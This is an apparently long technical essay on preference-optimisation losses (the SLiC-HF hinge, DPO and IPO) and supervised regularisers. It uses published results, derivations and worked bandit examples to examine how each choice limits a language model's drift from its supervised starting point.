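Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two regularisers, cross-entropy and KL divergence, perform similarly and that about 85% of the gain remains without either. The 85% figure depends a good deal on RedditTIFU, where cross-entropy lowered ROUGE-1 from 30.73 to 29.96 and KL divergence gave the same scores as no regulariser, to two decimal places, on all three measures. On the other three datasets, both regularisers helped, and only about three-quarters of the gain remained without them.

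The identical scores could come from a copying error or from a KL weight too small to change anything on that dataset. They are consistent with the printed averages to within rounding, so any copying error probably happened before the averaging. In the version published at ICLR 2023, Zhao and colleagues list the same experimental settings and still recommend the KL form.

The unregularised run may also have been at a slight disadvantage, because all three runs used the same learning rate and margin, and these settings probably suited cross-entropy. On three datasets, the cross-entropy run's scores exactly match those of a run from another comparison in the paper. For that comparison, Zhao and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and margin with cross-entropy in the loss.

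Even at face value, the regulariser adds only about 0.6 percentage points, less than the effect of the choice of starting checkpoint. In a separate comparison with a different ranking loss, choosing the SFT checkpoint by perplexity instead of ROUGE raised the gain from 3.96% to 4.93%.

These results are hard to reconcile with BRIO, in which a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer generate text. BRIO's list-wise loss, its length correction or longer training might explain why BRIO's model collapsed while the other lost only part of its gain. Neither paper isolates the cause, but the contrast suggests that the need for a supervised term depends on the ranking loss and on how long training runs.

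For the final 2-billion-parameter models, Zhao and colleagues used the token-level KL with a margin δ of 10. They fixed the product of λ and the learning rate at 10⁻⁵, so λ ranged from 1 to 10 depending on the dataset. In plain gradient descent, fixing this product fixes the size of the regulariser's step, while the hinge's step varies with the learning rate.

### The SLiC-HF experiments

For SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues used the cross-entropy form, citing 2022 results in which the two regularisers performed similarly. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Reddit posts, with pairs from three sources: 64,000 human comparisons used directly, SFT samples ordered by a reward model that scores one summary at a time, and SFT samples ordered by a ranking model that compares two. The reward and ranking models each had 11 billion parameters.

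| Source of pairs | Target output | Average words | Ranker win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs | Human reference | 41.03 | 82.92% |
| Samples, reward model | Human reference | 38.44 | 82.42% |
| Samples, reward model | Best-ranked sample | 38.58 | 83.52% |
| Samples, ranking model | Human reference | 37.96 | 86.21% |
| Samples, ranking model | Best-ranked sample | 37.50 | 85.51% |

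The choice of target made little difference. Human references gave a win rate 0.7 points higher with the ranking model, while best-ranked samples gave one 1.1 points higher with the reward model. With about 6,000 validation posts, sampling error alone gives each win rate a standard error of roughly half a point, so neither gap is good evidence that one target is better.

The ROUGE scores against the human references are another hint that the target had little influence. With the ranking model, the run trained on human references as targets scored 34.49 on ROUGE-1, slightly below the 34.69 of the run trained on best-ranked samples, even though training on the references should have brought the summaries closer to them. Both runs scored below the SFT model's 35.1. Perhaps λ was too small for the supervised term to matter, but the paper does not give its value.

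The supervised term also did not prevent summaries from getting longer. All five SLiC-HF models produced summaries averaging 37 to 41 words, against 24 for the SFT model. Fine-tuning on best-ranked samples alone produced summaries of only 28 words, so the targets explain only a small part of the increase. The rest must come mainly from the hinge loss or from its interaction with the supervised term.

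The supervised term may have failed to prevent this because training on a 27-word human summary teaches the model to stop after that summary, but gives it little information about when to stop after an opening it wrote itself. A larger λ might still have worked, since the model uses the same parameters for every opening. This remains untested, because every SLiC-HF run includes the supervised term and none varies its weight.

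### A direct test of the weight

In an appendix to the RSO paper, Liu and colleagues trained with the raw hinge loss on ranked SFT samples of Reddit summaries and tried five values of λ, the weight on the supervised term. They compared the results with the human-written target using both the ranking model that had labelled the training pairs and PaLM 2-L, a large language model that was not used in training.

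| λ | Win rate judged by PaLM 2-L | Win rate judged by the ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.34% | 90.15% |
| 0.5 | 67.64% | 90.45% |
| 5 | 67.79% | 90.25% |
| 50 | 67.84% | 90.83% |
| 500 | 67.44% | 90.06% |

The range is 0.50 points under PaLM 2-L and 0.77 under the ranking model. Liu and colleagues dropped the supervised term partly because there was so little to gain from it and partly to match DPO, which has none.

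At λ = 500, the model won 67.44% of the comparisons judged by PaLM 2-L, whereas the model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on the best samples with no hinge won only 53.77%. The gap is surprising because, in the loss as written, the supervised gradient at λ = 500 has at least 500 times the weight of the gradient from an unsaturated pair. One would therefore expect the hinge to have almost no influence and the model to resemble one that had only been fine-tuned further.

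The two terms may conflict less than their weights suggest. They act on different texts, and a large network can often widen the likelihood gap between two samples without making the human reference less probable. The SFT model has already learned from those references, so its average supervised gradient starts small. Alternatively, the code may scale the two terms differently from the printed formula, for instance by averaging over tokens in one and summing in the other. Until someone repeats the test, it is safer to conclude that the supervised term did not affect these scores than that a weight of 500 is harmless in general.

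### What quality scores reveal about drift

These experiments all measure quality, and none reports KL divergence from the SFT model. Although the two are related, KL can't be inferred from quality alone, because the quality curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted rises to a peak and then falls, so most scores occur at two distances from the start. Models at 0.5 and 1.6 times the peak's distance both reach about 85% of the best score. Since distance is the square root of KL, the second model has about ten times the KL of the first. Two values of λ with equal win rates could therefore have very different effects on drift.

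For each run, Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate under the ranking model. If the supervised term mainly prevents a decline late in training, this selection would hide most of the term's benefit by discarding the checkpoints where runs did worst. This is more plausible because Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping in their experiments.

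The main evaluations in both SLiC papers also used beam search, which looks for a highly probable output instead of sampling at random. Their scores describe the top of the model's distribution, whereas KL averages over all of it. A model could lose most of its variety, or start to produce nonsense in one in ten samples, without much change in the summary that beam search finds.

Scores can at least measure whether the change was harmful by the standard in use. Zhao and colleagues asked human raters to compare four summaries for each of 100 posts. The raters preferred SLiC-HF's summaries, however much the model had drifted by that checkpoint. They chose SLiC-HF's summary 73% of the time, the human reference 13%, and the SFT model's and the further fine-tuned model's 5% each. They also judged SLiC-HF's summaries factual slightly more often than the SFT model's, 96.56% against 94.85%.

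A score can stay nearly level while the outputs change. When Zhao and colleagues raised the number of samples per post from 8 to 64, the ranker win rate rose only from 86.21% to 86.41%, but the average summary grew from 37.96 words to 40.53.

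## The case that the shape of the loss controls drift

Since the weight on the supervised term made so little difference to SLiC's scores, the preference loss itself may limit how far the model moves. Azar and colleagues made this argument when they proposed IPO, and Tang and colleagues extended it to the hinge loss. They argue that drift depends on how the loss behaves once the preferred output is already well ahead of the other. At that point the hinge loss stops widening the gap and the squared loss narrows it, whereas DPO's logistic loss keeps widening it.

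### The push at each margin

Each loss is a function f of the scaled margin u = βρ. A gradient step on one pair changes the parameters in proportion to

−f′(u) · β · ∇ρ

The vector ∇ρ points in the direction that raises the margin fastest. For a given model and pair, it is the same under all three losses, so at equal β their gradients differ only in the factor −f′(u).

| Scaled margin u | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
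|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 | −8 |

(The hinge has a kink at u = 1, and the table takes its slope there as zero.)

The logistic push shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. Where the squared loss has negative entries, training narrows the gap again. If other updates move a pair from u = 5 to u = 10, the logistic loss falls by 0.007, the hinge loss stays at zero, and the squared loss rises by 65. No choice of β turns one of these curves into another, so *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) puts DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF in three different equivalence classes.

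The same comparison arises for classifiers that learn to score positive examples above negative ones. In *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise the squared loss for continuing to act on pairs the classifier already separates. They favour the squared hinge, (max(0, 1 − u))², which pushes harder on worse errors and has no effect once u reaches 1. Their goal is correct ranking, which further action on separated pairs doesn't improve. That action is useful for limiting drift, however, because it is the only part of any of these losses that opposes a margin's growth.

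The losses also differ in curvature, the second derivative f″(u). It is 2 everywhere for the squared loss. For the logistic loss it falls from 0.25 at u = 0 to 0.007 at u = 5, and for the hinge it is zero except at the kink. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) proves that a model with nearly minimal loss must be close in KL to a benchmark model, the one that minimises the expected loss on every pair. The bound loosens as curvature falls, and it requires data that cover the benchmark's outputs well. The benchmark is not the SFT model, so the theorem limits error rather than drift. It does show that when the loss is flat, one can infer little from a low loss value about how large the margins have become.

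In their summarisation runs, the average normalised margin at the end of training was about 73 nats with the logistic loss and about 5 with the squared loss. This gap overstates the effect of the loss's shape, because β was 0.1 in the logistic runs and 0.5 in the squared ones. Multiplied by β, the margins were about 7.3 and 2.3.

### Why certainty defeats the KL term

Azar and colleagues start from a general objective, to be maximised:

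E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ KL(P ‖ P_ref)

Here p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. The model in training generates y, and y′ comes from μ, the distribution that generated the outputs in the dataset. The function Ψ sets the value of a given preference probability q. If Ψ(q) is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

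Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.9933. An objective that rewards log-odds therefore gives a certain win infinite value, which no finite weight on the KL penalty can outweigh. This is why DPO's optimum gives zero probability to a response that always loses, at any β.

IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, so that no output can earn more than 1. The optimum becomes

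P*(y|x) ∝ P_ref(y|x) · exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ)

where p(y ≻ μ) is the chance that y beats a random output from μ. Because this chance lies between 0 and 1, no output's log-probability can end more than 1/τ away from its starting value. The forward and reverse KL are therefore both at most 1/τ, or 2/β in the notation used for the three losses. That is a limit on drift itself and not just on the margins of training pairs, and no such limit exists for DPO.

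Suppose a model has two possible outputs, equally likely at the start, and raters always choose the first. IPO's optimum gives the first output a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 for any τ.

In theory, RLHF has the same infinite optimum. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids it in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits and assigns finite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, though Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can replace some of it.

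This reasoning extends to other losses because, as Tang and colleagues prove, the global minimum of any loss in their family is also the RLHF optimum for a reward function fitted with the same loss. When the winner of a pair is certain, the logistic loss approaches its minimum only as the reward difference goes to infinity, whereas the hinge loss reaches its minimum once the difference is 1. If all the rewards for an input lie within a range W, the RLHF solution changes each log-probability by at most W/β.

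For the hinge loss, though, this limit depends on where training stops, because reward differences of 1 and 1,000 both give zero loss. The squared loss excludes such large differences. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise credits the quadratic form of IPO's loss with keeping log-probability ratios near the reference model's.

The limit also restricts how much IPO can correct a wrong ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes IPO as regression to a fixed lead over the reference model's log-ratio. A model can therefore reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly, just as it can under the normalised hinge. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that a single target for every pair strengthens the training signal on pairs that differ little in quality and weakens it on pairs that differ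 a lot.

### Three outputs, three comparisons

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a bandit problem with no input text and three possible outputs, a, b and c. Their model had one freely adjustable softmax score for each output. The data held three comparisons: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine, and repeated each run ten times. DPO ended with essentially all the probability on a at every value of τ, while IPO stayed near the reference model when τ was large.

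Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with six losses at β = 1, starting from equal probabilities. With the logistic loss, the exponential loss exp(−u) and the Savage loss 1/(1 + exp(u))², the model again converged on a. It stayed closer to the reference with the hinge, the squared hinge and the squared loss.

The bandit is small enough to solve by hand. The table gives a fresh calculation for β = 1, not published results.

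| Loss | a | b | c | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Squared | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.148 | 0.13 |
| Hinge | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.27 |
| Logistic (limit) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |

The squared loss cannot give all three pairs their target lead of 1. If a leads b by 1 and b leads c by 1, then a leads c by 2, and the loss penalises the excess. The loss is lowest at leads of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. The hinge does not penalise a lead of 2, so with small gradient steps it stops at leads of 1, 1 and 2. Its final reverse KL is twice that of the squared loss, although both have the same nominal margin.

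The logistic result is a limit, and how quickly a model approaches it depends on the optimiser. For one pair with free scores, plain gradient descent at β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01 would bring the margin to about 5.9 nats after 18,000 steps and 8.2 after 180,000. Each tenfold increase in training steps adds about 2.3/β nats. Adam approaches the limit faster because it rescales small gradients. Tang and colleagues regard the vanishing gradient of the logistic loss as a form of regularisation, though a weaker one.

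A finite limit may also be loose. At β = 0.1, the default in the TRL library, every lead in the table becomes ten times as large. The probability of a is then 99.87% under the squared loss and 99.995% under the hinge. With three outputs, that is close to what DPO does. But a lead of 10 nats is a much smaller change per token when it is spread over two texts of 100 tokens each.

Azar and colleagues describe another bandit, in which DPO drives an output that has never won a comparison to zero probability. This is a realistic worry, because most outputs in a large space appear in the data once or not at all. The logistic loss does push an output that appears only as a loser toward zero probability. But the dataset printed for the test is probably a misprint. It has a beating b once and b beating a once, and leaves c out, so both losses start at their minimum and neither method would change the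 policy.

### Outputs that the data leave out

The 1/τ limit on drift holds only if every output appears in the training data, as it does in the three-comparison bandit. Azar and colleagues show this in an appendix, using an example with three outputs and data that compare only the first two. Any model with the right ratio between those two minimises the IPO loss, whatever probability it gives the third. The loss then no longer limits KL, although it still limits the margin.

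Preference data for a language model cover a tiny share of the texts it could write. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* concludes that the optimum is almost never unique in practice and that IPO's KL regularisation therefore fails as well. The shape of the loss can still matter, but the guarantee covers only the margins, and any effect on KL has to come from how training moves the rest of the model.

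### The expansion near the starting point

Tang and colleagues also compare the losses at the beginning of training, when every normalised margin is near zero. There a smooth loss is close to its second-order Taylor expansion:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) βρ + ½ f″(0) β²ρ²

The linear term raises the margin, since f′(0) is negative. The quadratic term penalises any departure from ρ = 0 on the training pairs. Completing the square turns the expression into an IPO loss with a different scale:

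β′ = β · |f″(0)/f′(0)|

The ratio measures how strongly a loss restrains the margin relative to how strongly it pushes the margin. It is 1 for the squared loss. For the logistic loss, f′(0) is −1/2 and f″(0) is 1/4, so the ratio is 1/2. Early in training, DPO should therefore behave like IPO with half the β, or twice the target margin. Getting the same restraint from both would require a larger β for DPO, a prediction that Tang and colleagues then tested on language models.

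Setting the expansion's predicted stopping point, 1 divided by the ratio, beside the true one shows how far the theory reaches.

| Loss | Ratio | Predicted stopping point (u) | True stopping point (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 1/2 | 2 | none |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | none |
| Hinge | 0 | none | 1 |

The hinge's restraint comes entirely from its kink at u = 1, which does not affect the derivatives at zero. The hinge is a straight line around u = 0, so f″(0) = 0 and its ratio is zero, which taken literally would mean that it has no restraint at all. Tang and colleagues note that the expansion does not work for SLiC for this reason.

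The exponential loss has the same ratio as the squared loss, yet in the bandit it moved the model all the way to *a*, while the squared loss did not. The ratio describes the first steps away from the SFT model, while the tail of the loss determines what happens later. Anyone who claims that one loss restrains a model more than another therefore has to specify which stage they mean.

### Noisy labels

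So far the preferred output has always won. Real raters disagree, and disagreement changes the comparison considerably. Suppose raters choose y+ with probability p and the dataset holds many labels for the pair. The average loss is

p f(u) + (1 − p) f(−u)

because a reversed label reverses the sign of the margin. If the margin is free to take any value, the best u follows from setting the derivative to zero. It is log(p/(1 − p)) for the logistic loss and 2p − 1 for the squared loss, as Agarwal and colleagues also state. For the hinge, the average loss between u = −1 and u = 1 is a straight line with slope 1 − 2p, which falls for any p above 0.5. Beyond u = 1 the reversed labels make the loss rise again. The best margin is therefore 1 for every p between 0.5 and 1.

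| Share of raters who prefer y+ (p) | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | unbounded | 1 | 1 or more |

The best margin is larger under the hinge than under the logistic loss when p is below about 0.73, and smaller only above that, where raters largely agree. On a pair that splits raters 60 to 40, the hinge margin is about two and a half times as large. This is because the hinge margin in effect depends on which response the majority prefers, not on how large that majority is. The squared loss gives the smallest margin throughout, except at p = 1, where it ties with the smallest margin that minimizes the hinge.

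Tang and colleagues concede that the logistic, exponential and Savage losses should behave reasonably well in practice, because human preferences are almost never deterministic. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) show formally in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's optimum does return to the reference model as the regularisation weight grows, if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

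That result is hard to reconcile with one of Azar and colleagues' own examples. They report that DPO failed to stay near a uniform reference in a four-output bandit whose preference probabilities ranged from 0.01 to 0.99. With the exact probabilities, a large enough τ should have kept DPO near the reference. The failure may come from how they sampled or optimised.

When labels are noisy, the model also moves in a way that no choice of loss shape prevents. Suppose the SFT model already writes y+ and y− in the ratio 60 to 40, which matches raters' preferences, and a developer would be content with this. All three losses still push the model away from that ratio at ρ = 0. At β = 1, the share of y+ among the two outputs ends at 65% with the squared loss, 69% with the logistic loss and 80% with the normalised hinge. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves more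 generally that if a loss in this family improves a model on inputs where the reference is poor, it also moves the model away from the optimum on inputs where the reference was already optimal.

SLiC-HF's raw hinge is a partial exception, because its threshold does not depend on the SFT model's margin. With δ = 1, it would stop at 73% in this example. If the SFT model had started with a lead of δ, the raw hinge would have been zero for this pair from the start.

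### One label per pair

The table of optimal margins assumes that the training labels reflect the disagreement over each pair. Most preference datasets record only one label per pair, which cannot show disagreement. Even several labels can fail to show it, as Azar and colleagues point out for a pair with p = 0.8. Three independent labels will all favour y+ about 51% of the time, and five will do so about 33% of the time. Hu and colleagues attach the same caveat to their 2024 result on DPO, since a dataset with one label per pair may not satisfy its conditions.

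What the model can memorise determines whether it treats a single label as certain. If it can only learn broad features, such as a preference for accurate summaries, contradictory labels on similar pairs partly cancel and the effective p stays below 1. If it can fit each pair separately, every pair behaves as though p were 1. The bottom row of the table then applies, and the logistic loss widens every margin without limit, including those on mislabelled pairs. The hinge loss also moves mislabelled pairs the wrong way, but only until their margins reach the threshold.

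SLiC-HF's "sample and rank" variant makes the labels even more deterministic. A ranking model that always ranks a given pair the same way produces a p of 0 or 1, even if human raters would disagree about the pair. Under these conditions, a hinge should restrain margins much better than a logistic loss. The bandit experiments share these conditions, so they are more relevant to SLiC than their artificial data suggest.

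The hinge loss has the most predictable margin of the three. Its best margin does not depend on rater agreement or memorisation, so a developer can set that margin through β or δ alone. With the logistic loss, the final margin depends on label noise, model capacity and training time, which do not appear in the formula.

### The losses combined with a supervised term

All these comparisons leave out SLiC's second term. Agarwal and colleagues write that term as the cross-entropy over the SFT model's own distribution. The term is equivalent to a forward KL penalty only with this target. This version can be solved exactly for one pair when every output's probability can vary freely. The derivation and numbers that follow are new and unpublished.

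The loss to minimise is

f(m) − λ Σ P_ref(y) log P(y)

where m is the raw margin, f is one of the three preference losses with its threshold or target at 1, and the sum runs over all outputs. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the minimum requires a Lagrange multiplier ν. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

ν P(y+) = λ P_ref(y+) − f′(m)

ν P(y−) = λ P_ref(y−) + f′(m)

ν P(y) = λ P_ref(y) for every other output

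Adding up the equations over all outputs cancels the two f′(m) terms and leaves ν = λ. The solution is therefore

P(y+) = P_ref(y+) + t

P(y−) = P_ref(y−) − t

t = −f′(m)/λ

Probability mass t moves from the dispreferred output to the preferred one, and the probabilities of all other outputs stay the same, as in policy A. The shape of the preference loss affects only how much mass moves between the two outputs.

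In the earlier four-output example, y+ and y− both start at 0.30. For the logistic loss, the equations reduce to m = log(1 + 1/(0.3λ)). The table shows the final margin for each loss.

| λ | Hinge | Squared | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 3.54 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.81 |

When the supervised term is weak, the losses rank by drift as the shape argument predicts. The margins under the hinge and squared losses hardly change as λ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, whereas the margin under the logistic loss grows by 2.3 nats with each tenfold reduction. A strong supervised term reverses the order. At λ = 10, the logistic loss moves the model least because its gradient at a margin of zero is half the size of the hinge's.

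The differences in KL are smaller than the differences in margin. At λ = 0.1, the final reverse KL is 0.07 nats with the hinge loss and 0.34 with the logistic loss. At λ = 0.01, the logistic figure rises only to 0.40. It cannot exceed 0.42, because the pair holds 60% of the probability. The forward KL is more sensitive to an output whose probability falls close to zero. With the logistic loss, it is 0.66 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1.33 at λ = 0.01, compared with 0.07 for the hinge at both settings.

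For real texts, the margin on one pair can become very large without any measurable drift, provided that nothing else in the model changes. Suppose y+ and y− are 100-token texts whose tokens each have probability one half under the SFT model. At λ = 0.1, the margin would settle at about 72 nats with the logistic loss and at 1 nat with the hinge loss. The two texts together have so little probability that both KL divergences would be below 10⁻²⁸ nats with either loss.

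In a neural network, outputs share parameters, so updates that widen the margin also affect other texts, and the shape of the loss still matters. A logistic loss keeps producing these updates until the margin reaches 72 nats, whereas a hinge loss stops at 1. How much drift the extra updates cause depends on how they affect all the other texts.

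## The case that the supervised term controls drift

A loss of any shape that depends only on the margin can reach its minimum while both outputs become less likely. Researchers who stress this point therefore want a separate term that keeps the probability of good text from falling. Because probabilities sum to one, probability that stays on good text cannot move to worse text. SLiC has had such a term from the start, but most of the argument for it comes from work on DPO, where the log-probability of preferred outputs often falls during training.

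### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this fall likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred outputs. They call it benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those outputs are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with one token indicating whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens for one epoch, then ran DPO on a single random prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred token. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

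| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains by tokens of different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

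In the "Yes over No" rows, the probability went mostly to variants such as lowercase "yes", which is harmless. The shift was harmful when the two tokens had similar meanings. For example, training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long outputs, conflicts between examples or the initial fine-tuning. But this experiment used one prompt and one-token outputs, and Razin and colleagues found similar results in base models without that fine-tuning. The results were also similar with IPO in place of DPO, so a loss that pulls large margins back does not prevent displacement.

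A hinge loss alone does not prevent drift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* includes a toy test in which a small recurrent network picks one of three actions at each step of a tree. The data contain one preference between two paths. The network was first trained on the preferred path with supervised learning, then with DPO, IPO or the normalised hinge. Under all three losses, it ended up putting substantial probability on paths outside the data, and the paths in the pair became less likely.

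Displacement can also matter in practice. When Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests through preference training, its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

### Why both outputs fall together

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) attributes the joint movement to "gradient entanglement". Write g₊ and g₋ for the gradients of log P(y+|x) and log P(y−|x). A small step that widens the margin changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

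change in log P(y+|x): ‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋

change in log P(y−|x): g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖²

If the inner product g₊·g₋ exceeds ‖g₊‖², both outputs become less likely. Suppose ‖g₊‖² is 4, ‖g₋‖² is 9 and the inner product is 5. The log-probability of the preferred output then falls by 1 and that of the dispreferred output falls by 4, so the margin grows by 3.

The logistic, hinge and squared losses all widen a single pair's margin in the same direction, so small gradient steps take the model along the same path under each. The shape of the loss determines only how fast the model moves along that path and where it stops, whereas adding a supervised term changes the path.

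Razin and colleagues use the model's last layer to explain which tokens gain probability. That layer scores each possible next token by the inner product of a hidden vector and that token's vector. Raising the score of "No" relative to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which also raises the score of any other token whose vector points that way.

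In an invented example, three tokens lie on a line, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, and training can move the hidden state only along that line. When the state moves right, "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains more than either. Fixed differences between the tokens give starting probabilities of 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes". The hinge is max(0, threshold − ρ), and "No" is also the target output.

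| Loss | No | Never | Yes | Growth of the margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85% | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Hinge, threshold 1 | 68% | 3% | 29% | 1 |
| Hinge, threshold 2 | 24% | 0.4% | 76% | 2 |
| Hinge, threshold 2, with λ = 1 | 48% | 1% | 51% | 1.44 |
| Hinge, threshold 2, with λ = 5 | 81% | 6% | 13% | 0.50 |

A lower threshold and a supervised term both limit the damage, but the supervised term does so by preventing most of the requested change. No model along this line can widen the margin by 2 nats and keep "Yes" rare, so dropping the pair from the data would be the better remedy.

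Razin and colleagues similarly found in their refusal experiment that removing pairs that scored high on output similarity prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding a supervised term. They computed each pair's score by summing the model's hidden vectors over each output, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred output's sum. In their theory, a supervised term does reduce displacement, so the dispute is over how much it can reduce it alone.

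### How the term and the hinge work together

Suppose a supervised term with target y+ and weight λ is added for the entangled pair. While the hinge is unsaturated, log P(y+|x) changes by 4(1 + λ) − 5 per unit step, so it rises instead of falling when λ is above 0.25. The margin grows by 3 − λ per unit step instead of 3. On any pair that suffers displacement, the supervised term slows the margin's growth because it raises the log probability of y− faster than that of y+.

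Once the hinge is flat, the supervised term narrows this pair's margin until the hinge becomes active again. If the gradients stay roughly constant and λ is below 3, the margin then stays near the threshold while both outputs regain probability. Displacement early in training can therefore reverse later while the pair keeps its required margin. This assumes that the supervised target is y+. If the target is a human-written summary, as in some SLiC-HF runs, the supervised term raises the probability of y+ only if the summary and y+ have similar gradients.

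### The adversarial-regulariser theorem

The most formal argument for a supervised term comes from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. They trace overoptimisation to text on which the preference data say little. Many reward functions fit the same data, and some give high scores to bad text that no rater ever saw. Their remedy is to choose the model that does best under the least favourable reward function, among those that fit the data reasonably well:

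max over P, min over r of { c · E[r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − β KL(P ‖ P_ref)] + L(r) }

Here y comes from the model P, and y′ comes from a fixed "baseline policy" P_base. L(r) is the average logistic loss of the reward function r on the preference pairs, and c is the weight of the pessimism (η in the paper). An unfavourable r would fit badly and raise L(r) where the data determine rewards well, but elsewhere r can fall with almost no increase in L(r). A model therefore gains nothing by moving to unfamiliar text.

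The baseline is necessary because preference data determine only differences in reward. Without it, the minimisation could lower every reward by the same amount, which would leave L(r) unchanged and give no information about which text is risky. Comparing the model's reward with that of P_base prevents this, since a uniform shift changes both equally. Liu and colleagues require the data to cover the baseline and suggest using the distribution of preferred outputs as the baseline.

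The max–min problem looks impractical for a language model, but it reduces to an ordinary loss in three steps:

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum. A minimax theorem permits this because the objective is concave in P and, under their assumptions on the set of reward functions, behaves as a convex function of r.
2. Solve the maximisation over P exactly. For a fixed r, it is the RLHF problem, whose optimal value is β log Z(x).
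3. Rewrite the reward in terms of the model, as in DPO's derivation. The Z(x) terms cancel, and the baseline's reward leaves a cross-entropy term.

Apart from a constant, the result is

cβ · E[−log P(y′|x)] + E[log(1 + exp(−βρ))]

with the first average over outputs from P_base and the second over the preference pairs. This is DPO plus a supervised term with λ = cβ. The KL penalty makes the best P for each r unique, which Liu and colleagues use to prove that the solution of the swapped problem also solves the original one.

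### Coverage and the guarantee

The guarantee compares the trained model with any other policy P′ that the data cover, where a coefficient C measures coverage. For each candidate reward function, the average error on the reward difference between P′ and P_base is divided by the root-mean-square error on the training pairs. C is the largest of these ratios, or zero if none is positive. If C is small, a reward function that is wrong about P′ must also be noticeably wrong on the training pairs. The dataset doesn't need to cover bad text, as long as it covers P′ and P_base.

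If the true reward lies in the set under consideration and all rewards lie between 0 and R, then with high probability the trained model's true reward falls short of that of P′ by at most

[√6 (1 + exp(R))² (C² + 1) ι + 4 KL(P′ ‖ P_ref)] / (4√N)

N is the number of preference pairs, the KL is an average over inputs, and ι grows slowly with the complexity of the reward set. The shortfall shrinks as 1/√N, but the constant can be very large. With 60,000 pairs and R = 5, which allows preference probabilities up to 99.3%, the first term is at least 56. Rewards span only 5, so the bound is uninformative at that size and remains so until there are at least 7.5 million pairs. The bound is far tighter for R = 1.

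The theorem also bounds lost reward, not distance from the SFT model. Liu and colleagues motivate the method with an example that shows the difference. The reference model gives outputs a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and in the only comparison, a beats b. DPO's loss is lowest whenever b has zero probability, so one solution gives a and c half each, although c is the worst output. The supervised term excludes that solution and puts all the probability on a. This is a better result, but the drift is barely smaller, with a reverse KL of about 0.80 nats compared with 0.86 for the DPO solution.

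### Whether the result extends to a hinge

Liu and colleagues treat only the logistic loss, but their reduction uses only the facts that this loss is convex in the reward and depends on just the difference between two rewards. The hinge max(0, 1 − r(x, y+) + r(x, y−)) has both properties, so the same three steps, under the same conditions on the reward set, give the normalised hinge plus a supervised term with weight cβ.

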